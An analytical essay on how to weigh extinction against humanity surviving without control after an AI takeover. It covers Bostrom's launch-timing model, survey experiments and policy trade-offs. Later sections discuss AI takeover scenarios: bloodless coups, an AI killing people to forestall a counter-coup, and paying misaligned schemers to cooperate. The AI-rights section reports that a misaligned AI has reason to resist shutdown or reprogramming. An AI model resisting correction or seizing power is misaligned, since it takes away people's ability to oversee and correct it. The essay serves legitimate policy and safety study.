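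In response to the footnote about the share of people who die, one reader proposed a launch that would be certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is again 42 years, so the simple formula rates this launch as better than not launching, and as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live that long. The reader thought almost everyone would find the proposed launch abhorrent. It is arguably better than risking everyone's death, though, since its 240 million survivors could carry on human history.

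Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes were the same. He also suggested that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The first reply is fair, but the reader noted that the later models still recommend launching at substantial risks, such as the 21% above, and that one can convert those risks into a certain number of deaths in the same way. The moral distinction is less convincing, because a company that deploys a system it believes has a one in five chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

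### Children and humanity's future

People alive today care about more than how long and how well they live. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the forum discussion that they also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Even someone who ignores future generations should count these preferences, because existing people hold them.

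Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but he thinks those about family roughly cancel out. He thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he put off and might never write. He expects AI to help people understand the world by explaining it, and points out that most people already use devices they don't understand.

Putting off the second preference leaves a large gap. Another reader said that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile but lived out happy lives, even though nobody alive would lose any years of life. Bostrom answered that governments still act more as if they serve current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He may be right, but a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction, and even a little concern for them has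 a big effect on the recommended wait.

One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years to launch superintelligence instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance that the launch kills everyone would fall from 19% to 6%.

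Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can use the same formula, replacing the 2.5% yearly chance of dying with the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1%, the wait is 29 years and the risk at launch is just under 1%. People alive today could then expect about 690 years of life instead of 1,120, because roughly half of them would die before the launch.

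Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his all-things-considered view. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which competing moral theories each have some influence. The 8 months are therefore an input to a decision, and a parliament with even a few longtermist members might settle on something closer to 11 years.

### Curing ageing without superintelligence

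The case for launching soon assumes that, without superintelligence, people will keep dying at today's rates. Bostrom also considers a scenario in which medicine alone cuts death rates enough to raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If AGI is available today and the starting risk is 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 15 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail.

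The omission matters even in the simplest model. Let b be the chance that people now alive would reach 1,400 years without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then 97.1% × (1 − b), so a 10% chance lowers it only to 87%. But the same 10% chance reverses the result for the forecast of 20% extinction, 75% survival without control and 5% success, if losing control also means losing the chance of a medical breakthrough. Launching would then give an expected 100 years, while never launching would give 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176. Launching becomes the worse choice once b exceeds about 4.4%.

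It is uncertain whether the chance is that high. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He agreed that better medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm from waiting, and thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause late instead of early. He also thought there was a decent chance that cryonics, which freezes bodies for later revival, already preserves people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He gave no numerical probabilities for these claims.

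### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for what it might encourage. He calls its focus on existing people a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom disclaim responsibility for reckless results by saying he only did a calculation. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work, which there may not be time to do.

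Häggström also objects that the paper counts well-being instead of what people want. If people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. Bostrom cites a little evidence that people value extra years more than others assume. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But those patients were choosing between health and time for themselves, with no danger to anyone else.

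Häggström's most important objection is that the paper does not address consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks the launch should at least require the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, since surgeons ask for their patients' consent.

When another reader raised a similar problem with the comparison, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that the analysis could inform the decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. He added that this decision will probably not be made in the most legitimate way, so it is useful to know which direction to push. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a gain in average life expectancy can't replace consent, because the people who would refuse the gamble die with everyone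 else if it fails.

Häggström still fears that policymakers and AI executives will take the paper as permission to hurry. Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but in the forum discussion he accepted that people would plausibly quote it more loosely.

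## Experiments and polls on how people rank extinction against survival

The loss weights discussed so far come from theories and models. Psychologists have also asked ordinary people how bad extinction would be, and respondents mostly gave little weight to the lost future unless the question mentioned it. None of the experiments tested survival without control, but one is close enough to suggest a rough limit on w.

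### Which difference is greater?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars into an experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone

Parfit's lesser war killed 99%, and the researchers chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who thinks mainly about the victims should choose it, while someone who thinks mainly about the future should choose the second, because only the last outcome ends human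 history. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The main British sample had 1,251 people, and about a fifth of them saw this original version. The others saw one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover if some people survived. In the last, humanity would have a very long and happy future, with no wars or crime, unless it went extinct.

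The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They ran only two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
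|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long, happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra version supports the first part, since people probably feel less for zebras than for human victims. The evidence for the second part is less clear, because the reminder both drew attention to the future and told participants that survivors could recover, which the original version didn't mention. Anyone who assumed that an 80% catastrophe would also end civilisation had a good longtermist reason to choose the first difference. Some of the rise from 23% to 50% could therefore come from the new information about recovery.

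### What the answers imply about w

If the loss from extinction is 1, choosing the first difference implies that the loss from the 80% catastrophe is more than 0.5. Most people made this choice in the original version. Counting only deaths would put the loss from that catastrophe at 0.8.

That differs from w because the 80% catastrophe kills most people but leaves humanity a future, whereas a bloodless takeover kills no one but may destroy that future. Someone who gives the catastrophe a high weight because of the deaths should give the takeover a low one.

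The following calculation is original and does not appear in the 2019 paper. Let x be the share of the loss from extinction that comes from losing the future, with deaths accounting for the rest. If humanity fully recovers from the 80% catastrophe, its loss is

0.8 × (1 − x)

which is more than 0.5 only if x is below 0.375. A takeover that does no harm to people now alive can lose at most x, so anyone who chose the first difference should set w below 0.375.

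This assumes participants expected a recovery, so the version with the reminder is the best to use. About half of the British participants who read it would have a w below 0.375, compared with 23% of those who read about the very long, happy future. The other participants could have a w of up to 1, depending on how much of the future they think people would keep under AI rule.

The limit is rough because it assumes that the death of 80% of people is 80% as bad as the death of everyone, and because it leaves out participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order. Those participants made up 17% of the British sample who saw the original version and 34% of the students. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world.

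The sterilisation version is closer to a bloodless takeover, because everyone now alive lives on while humanity loses its future. But participants compared 100% sterility with 80% sterility, not with 100% death. The study could have estimated x directly by asking how bad universal sterility would be as a fraction of how bad it would be for everyone to die, although people who want children would also count their own loss.

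### Later surveys about extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans and Chinese people from 2022 to 2024. The surveys did not repeat the comparison with an 80% catastrophe. In three samples, 66% to 70% of respondents said extinction within about a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first two go beyond the immediate deaths, so people seem to care about the future when a questionnaire lists it as a reason.

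The surveys also illustrate why it matters to ask people to compare outcomes. Asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans in one sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked eight issues and placed extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. High concern about losing control would be just as hard to interpret without a comparison.

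### The Effective Altruism Forum's debate week

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a week-long debate about extinction and the quality of the future. Users moved a slider to show how far they agreed that, "on the margin", making "our extinction" less likely is a better use of effort than improving the futures in which it doesn't happen. "On the margin" referred to the next available person or grant, "our extinction" meant the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth, and the second option covered increasing value by means other than reducing extinction risk. In *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), the organiser, Toby Tremlett, placed irreversibly bad futures, such as life under an immortal dictator, under the second option.

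Tremlett's later review, *All forum events I've been involved in retrospective*, counts 370 votes but does not give the split between agreement and disagreement. The split would reveal little about w anyway, because "our" in the statement covers any intelligent life from Earth. As MacAskill pointed out in a note on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page, such life would still exist if AIs killed every human and built their own civilisation. Someone whose main aim was to stop superintelligence from killing everyone could therefore vote against the statement, as could someone whose main aim was to stop it from taking control peacefully, so the vote can't show which outcome people think is worse.

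Voters also didn't all use the same definition. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), one voter agreed with the statement after choosing to ignore the footnote that defined "our". During the week, Tremlett also suggested that a takeover by AIs with no moral value should count as extinction after all. The words "on the margin" made the votes harder to interpret, because they made the question about where extra effort would achieve most. One voter agreed mostly out of pessimism about finding other ways to improve the future, and someone could agree for that reason while still thinking that a bad future would be as great a loss as extinction.

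The voters were also an atypical group, since they were users of a specialist forum who chose to take part. *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) says that the community shares some "weird" opinions compared with the general population. The 2019 experiment gives some idea of the gap. Of the existential-risk supporters it recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, compared with about a fifth of the British and American public.

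### Public opinion about control

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the public directly how bad it would be to survive without control. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) perhaps came closest, asking people how strongly they agreed with statements of concern about humans losing control to AI. One person might agree because they expect a loss of control to kill them, and another because they would hate to live under AI rule even in comfort. Both would give the same answer, although the second has a much higher w.

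*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom about everyday decisions, including medical diagnosis, hiring and the release of prisoners. It finds that people came to want more human control. In most scenarios, far fewer people wanted AI to decide while humans only supervised, though for hiring that share rose slightly, from about 18% to 20%. These answers don't show whether people value control for itself or for the decisions it leads to, since someone may want a human doctor in charge only because they expect a better diagnosis. The survey experiment on democracy described earlier did separate free elections from income and healthcare, but it didn't ask what risk of death people would accept to keep them.

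### Why a ranking is not enough

Even a survey that asked people to rank extinction against survival without control would give only a limit on w. If respondents ranked extinction as worse, w would be below 1, but it could be 0.99 or 0.01.

Ryan Greenblatt posted a ranking of this kind below the debate week's announcement. From better to worse, it included:

1. human control with power spread about as democratically as now
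2. a human dictator
3. the destruction of all life on Earth, before any AI takeover
4. a takeover by misaligned AI
5. the same destruction of life on Earth, but with no aliens to use the galaxies instead

Greenblatt doesn't expect most takeovers to cause human extinction, but he ranks takeover below the destruction of all life on Earth because aliens might make better use of the galaxies than the AIs would. His w for takeover is above 1 if extinction means the third outcome and below 1 if it means the fifth. We can't tell from the ranking how far w is from 1 in either case.

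### A question that would measure w

To measure how much better people think one outcome is than another, a survey has to ask how much risk they would accept. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill explains that we normally define amounts of value using gambles. His example is a choice between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If extinction is worth nothing, anyone who refuses the gamble must think the larger utopia is less than ten times as good as the smaller one.

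A survey could use the same method to measure w by offering two options:

- **AI rule:** AI permanently makes every major decision. Everyone now alive lives a comfortable life of ordinary length.
- **Human control:** Humans keep control and have a good future, but first there is a chance p that everyone dies.

The interviewer would raise p until the respondent had no preference between the two. If extinction has a loss of 1 and the good future has a loss of 0, then

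w = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Someone who would accept at most a 5% risk of extinction to avoid AI rule has a w of 0.05, and someone who would accept up to 95% has a w of 0.95.

The question would have to say how long people live if they keep control. Earlier in this report, increasing that figure from 40 years to 1,400 raised w from 0 to 0.97 for the same comfortable survivor. The question would also have to say whether future generations are born under AI rule and how they live. Reminders about the future changed many answers in the 2019 experiment, so it would be useful to give only some respondents a reminder.

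If a poll asks people what risk of their own death they would accept to avoid losing control to AI, their answers measure only s, the loss to each survivor. Someone who would accept a 5% risk of dying but a 40% risk of human extinction probably thinks humanity would lose much more than people alive today would.

However, people might refuse to gamble with everyone's lives even if they would hate AI rule, which would make w look too low. Researchers could instead ask respondents to compare two programmes that only reduce risk. One lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and the other lowers the chance of survival without control by n points. If a respondent thinks they are equally good when n is 4, then w is 1/4. Schubert and colleagues asked their existential-risk supporters a similar question, about whether to prevent painless extinction or a catastrophe that kills half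 of humanity but is followed by a full recovery. But respondents answered on a seven-point scale with no probabilities, so their answers can't be converted into a weight.

Some people will have a w below 0 or above 1, so the survey should begin by asking which of the three outcomes is best and which is worst. A respondent who thinks AI rule is worse than extinction could choose between certain extinction and a gamble with a chance p of AI rule and otherwise a good future. If they have no preference when p is 50%, w is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. A respondent who prefers AI rule to human control has a negative w and would accept no risk to avoid AI rule. Without the opening question, the survey would record that w as 0.

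The answers might still be unstable. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median answer was 20%. The median was only 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about a city of one million. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh probabilities against stakes did not significantly change this threshold. A survey of w should therefore vary the order of its questions and the probability it starts from, and ask each person about both the gamble and the two programmes. If someone's answers imply a w of 0.1 on one question and 0.8 on the other, neither number reliably measures what they value.

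## Choosing policies when the two counts disagree

Governments and funders have to choose policies even though nobody has reliably measured the loss weight w. Many of their choices don't depend on w. Preventing an AI takeover saves lives and keeps humans in control, so it is worth doing whether one counts only people alive today or every future generation. The weight matters when policies that mainly save lives compete for money or researchers with policies that mainly protect human control.

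### Two policies and a reversal

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover. As in Redwood Research's notes, a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction and otherwise kills 35% of people. A longtermist sets w at 0.95, and the present-generation count includes only deaths. Then

expected deaths: 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35) = 10.25% of people

longtermist loss: 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 19.25% of the loss from extinction

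Policy A cuts the chance of extinction after a takeover from 25% to 10%. Policy B cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to 18%. Each policy leaves the other probability unchanged.

| Policy | Expected deaths prevented | Cut in longtermist loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: less deadly takeover | 1.95% of people (156 million) | 0.15 points |
| B: less likely takeover | 1.03% of people (82 million) | 1.93 points |

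Policy A prevents nearly twice as many deaths as Policy B, but B prevents almost 13 times as much loss of long-term value. Policy A mostly turns extinction into survival without control, which at w = 0.95 avoids only a twentieth of the long-term loss from extinction. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, A would get no credit because both outcomes are existential catastrophes.

The ranking flips when w is about 0.56. If 35% of people die, w reaches that level when each survivor loses about 32% of what they would lose by dying. Someone who counts only living people could prefer B too, for example by measuring the loss against a good AI future with 1,400-year lives. Only people who ignore future generations and think survivors lose fairly little would prefer A.

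### Making a takeover less deadly

*Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict*, an online post, suggests three ways to save lives without preventing a takeover: making any takeover a bloodless coup, replacing fighting with negotiation, or making the less lethal routes to power the easier ones. Negotiation is difficult because an AI may gain a lot by striking first without warning, so the post suggests secret talks or advance commitments to yield a large share of control. Its author doesn't know whether any of this would work, and says the direct effects don't clearly matter to longtermists, which might explain why few people have tried. Defences against failed takeover attempts could also save lives, since those attempts could kill many people even if a later one succeeds.

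Commenters on the post warned that an AI might kill people after a bloodless coup because it couldn't rule out that they were planning a counter-coup. An early AI short of computing power might not be able to watch everyone. By one rough estimate, it could read only about five tokens (fragments of words) per person per minute. People might then be safest if they could convince the AI that they couldn't regain power.

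Policy A could improve one count while worsening the other. Suppose survivors would otherwise have a 20% chance of regaining control and everything they had lost, and Policy A works by removing that chance. Expected deaths would still fall by 1.95% of people, but the longtermist loss would rise from 16.4% to 19.1%.

### Preventing takeover

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, then paying them to cooperate. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. If its utility from wealth of w̃ dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w̃), it prefers cooperation once the offer reaches about $394, because that amount gives it a utility of about 0.98 and even complete control of the universe would give it only 1. The method fails with an AI that is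 nearly certain it would win, so it is mainly useful for managing earlier, weaker systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating such systems for helping to make later ones safe.

Deals of this kind do well on both counts if they give the AI a small share of resources, but larger deals do well only on the count of deaths. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe in return for giving up a 50% chance of all of it. A longtermist who also values resources proportionally would lose at least 50% of the future by making that deal, and about 48% on average by letting the AI try to take over. For someone who counts only deaths, the deal would save 26% of humanity and lose nothing. Forethought adds that the AI might not believe such an offer, and that an AI with that much wealth might soon be able to seize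 the rest.

### Protecting control when no lives are at stake

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that under current law, a company has strong reason to shut down or reprogram a misaligned AI, which gives the AI strong reason to resist. This creates a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't be left to sue. But many small trades, such as computing power for a cancer cure, could make continued peace worth more to each side than victory.

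If trade keeps the peace and humans stay in charge, both counts favour these rights. But the post on violent conflict also treats it as a takeover if misaligned AIs acquire most of the power legally, by gaining property rights and becoming extremely wealthy. Rights could therefore replace a violent takeover with a peaceful one. Someone counting deaths would consider that a great success, while a longtermist would see almost no improvement. Salib and Goldstein say the rights are not a panacea but are a prerequisite for imposing enforceable legal duties on AIs.

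A cap on how much AIs may own, or a rule that people must always be able to replace the AIs that run a government, would have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a separate 10% chance that people peacefully and permanently hand over control, and a law cuts this to 8%. The law would prevent no deaths, but it would lower the longtermist loss by 1.9 points, about as much as Policy B.

### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

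Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not ask governments to adopt their values. A "strong longtermist policy", as they use the term, treats the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Such a policy might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would require higher taxes and cuts to pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would not tolerate this for long, so they call such a policy democratically unacceptable. By contrast, US agencies already use cost-benefit analysis, which relies largely on what citizens would pay to protect themselves.

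They also argue that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. One reason is that the best measures for protecting the long-term future, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, are also cheap ways to save lives now. The other is that extra spending soon achieves much less, partly because measures overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

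They accept that the two policies would differ in places. Cost-benefit analysis gives more weight than longtermism does to preventing nuclear war, which could kill billions but would probably not end humanity. It also gives little support to "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today. Their main example is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation.

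Shulman and Thornley would fund these through "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would build extensive refuges. In their view, longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but should not lobby, even in private, for more than citizens are willing to fund. If they did, other citizens might reasonably fear what longtermists would do with power, and shut them out.

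### Does the argument cover survival without control?

The argument works well for Policy B. At $7 million per life, B would be worth about $24 trillion to Americans before discounting, and A about $45 trillion. These sums are too large to take literally, but both policies would pass a cost-benefit test at any realistic price. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure that passes, so the ranking of A and B matters only if something other than money is scarce, such as skilled researchers or political attention. If officials could pursue only one policy and chose A, they would achieve about 8% of B's longtermist benefit, far less than "almost as much".

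It works much less well for the law against a peaceful handover. Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, so the law has no benefit in their calculation. On a forecast like Nesov's, in which comfortable disempowerment is by far the most likely outcome, their calculation would leave out most of the longtermist loss. Safety research might still prevent both catastrophe and disempowerment, but the calculation would not justify funding measures that protect only human control.

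Refuges help if a pandemic or nuclear war leaves survivors free to rebuild. People who emerge from a refuge into a world run by superintelligent AI are not free to rebuild, so at best the refuge has prevented extinction without preserving human control.

A better answer is to count what living people would pay to govern themselves. They would be the first to lose self-government, so its value isn't purely longtermist. If losing it were only 1% as bad for each American as dying, a law that cut the chance of a peaceful handover by two percentage points would be worth about $460 billion before discounting, which is more than the cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole package. Their method could therefore support such a law if agencies measured this loss. The survey experiment in which people gave great weight to free elections suggests that people do place some value on self-government.

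The claim about diminishing returns faces a harder objection, because one of the most effective ways to reduce AI risk may be to wait, and people alive today might die during the wait. In the earlier example from Bostrom's timing model, waiting 8 months was best for present people's life expectancy, while waiting 29 years was best for humanity's survival. If the model is right, the present-generation policy leaves nearly all of the 20% starting risk in place. The gap shrinks if superintelligence would do less for medicine. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait under the same formula would be about 11 years, with a risk of about 6% at launch. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that cautious regulation could deprive people of life-extending technologies, but their estimate of spending on safety research doesn't include that loss.

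### Averaging across moral theories

If someone is unsure whether future generations should count at all, the simplest response is to act on the theory that seems most likely, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain why this can go wrong. A person who is 90% confident in utilitarianism but divides that confidence equally among ten versions has 9% in each. If they put the other 10% in egoism, egoism becomes their favourite theory, even though they are 90% sure it is false.

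MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend averaging instead in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*. A person scores the options under each theory, then weights each score by how likely they think the theory is to be true. This treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and by the same reasoning they should give weight to a theory that is probably false if a lot would be at stake if it were true.

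When moral views disagree about population size, the view with more at stake can determine the choice even if it has low credence. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, with a person-affecting view. They suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1% of its wellbeing to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The expected gain is 700 million future lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million present lives. After subtracting the sacrifice, the total view has 99 times as much at stake as the person-affecting view. Averaging the two views by credence therefore favors the sacrifice whenever someone's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence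 in the person-affecting view.

Policy A saves 74 million more present lives than Policy B. If humanity would lose 95% of that million-year future in a takeover, B saves the equivalent of about 1.2 trillion more future lives than A. The same averaging method then favours B for anyone who gives longtermism more than about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being right.

Critics call this fanaticism, because a theory that someone almost entirely rejects determines their decisions. Greaves and Ord agree that this is sometimes absurd. For example, a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful should not lead anyone to do it. But they think an honest enquirer should give the total view and its close relatives a credence of at least about 1%, which makes the extinction case more like buying insurance. They don't think it unreasonable to reject averaging because of these results, though they ask what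 would replace it.

The result also depends on how one compares the theories' units. The calculations above assume that both theories value a present life equally and disagree only about future ones. One could instead rescale each theory so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. If the options are A, B and doing nothing, B then wins only when credence in longtermism exceeds about 34%. There is no agreed way to choose between this threshold and one of 1 in 17,000. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the median score, or an average that leaves out the extremes. With only two theories, the median follows whichever has more than half the credence, so it ignores the stakes almost completely.

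### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord prefer to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, regardless of how much is at stake according to that theory. The delegates bargain and then vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority something. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an option with hardly any support from being chosen by luck.

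Suppose someone has 60% credence in present-generation accounting and 40% in longtermism. If the parliament must choose between A and B and no deal is possible, A wins by 60 votes to 40. If it can divide the money, and half the money achieves 70% of each policy's effect, the split prevents deaths among 1.99% of people and cuts the longtermist loss by 1.45 points. The lottery's expected results are only 1.58% and 0.86 points, so both groups should accept the split. They could also trade votes. If the law against a peaceful handover costs almost nothing, present-generation delegates can support it in exchange for longtermist votes for A. Shulman and Thornley's political compromise is similar but is between real groups of citizens.

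*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes the original parliamentary proposal as under-specified, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that there are many possible voting rules and no agreement on the best. A parliament's preferences can also be circular. With three equally credible theories, it might prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Settling every decision in one grand bargain would avoid this, but nobody could work out what the bargain would be. Newberry and Ord think that such inconsistency is almost unavoidable if a method is to avoid fanaticism.

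A simpler option for donors is to divide their donations among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to their credence in each theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss this approach in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A foundation with 60% credence in present-generation accounting could spend 60% of its budget on making takeovers less deadly and 40% on preventing them. A legislature deciding whether AIs may own property can't split its decision this way, because the same law has to apply to everyone.
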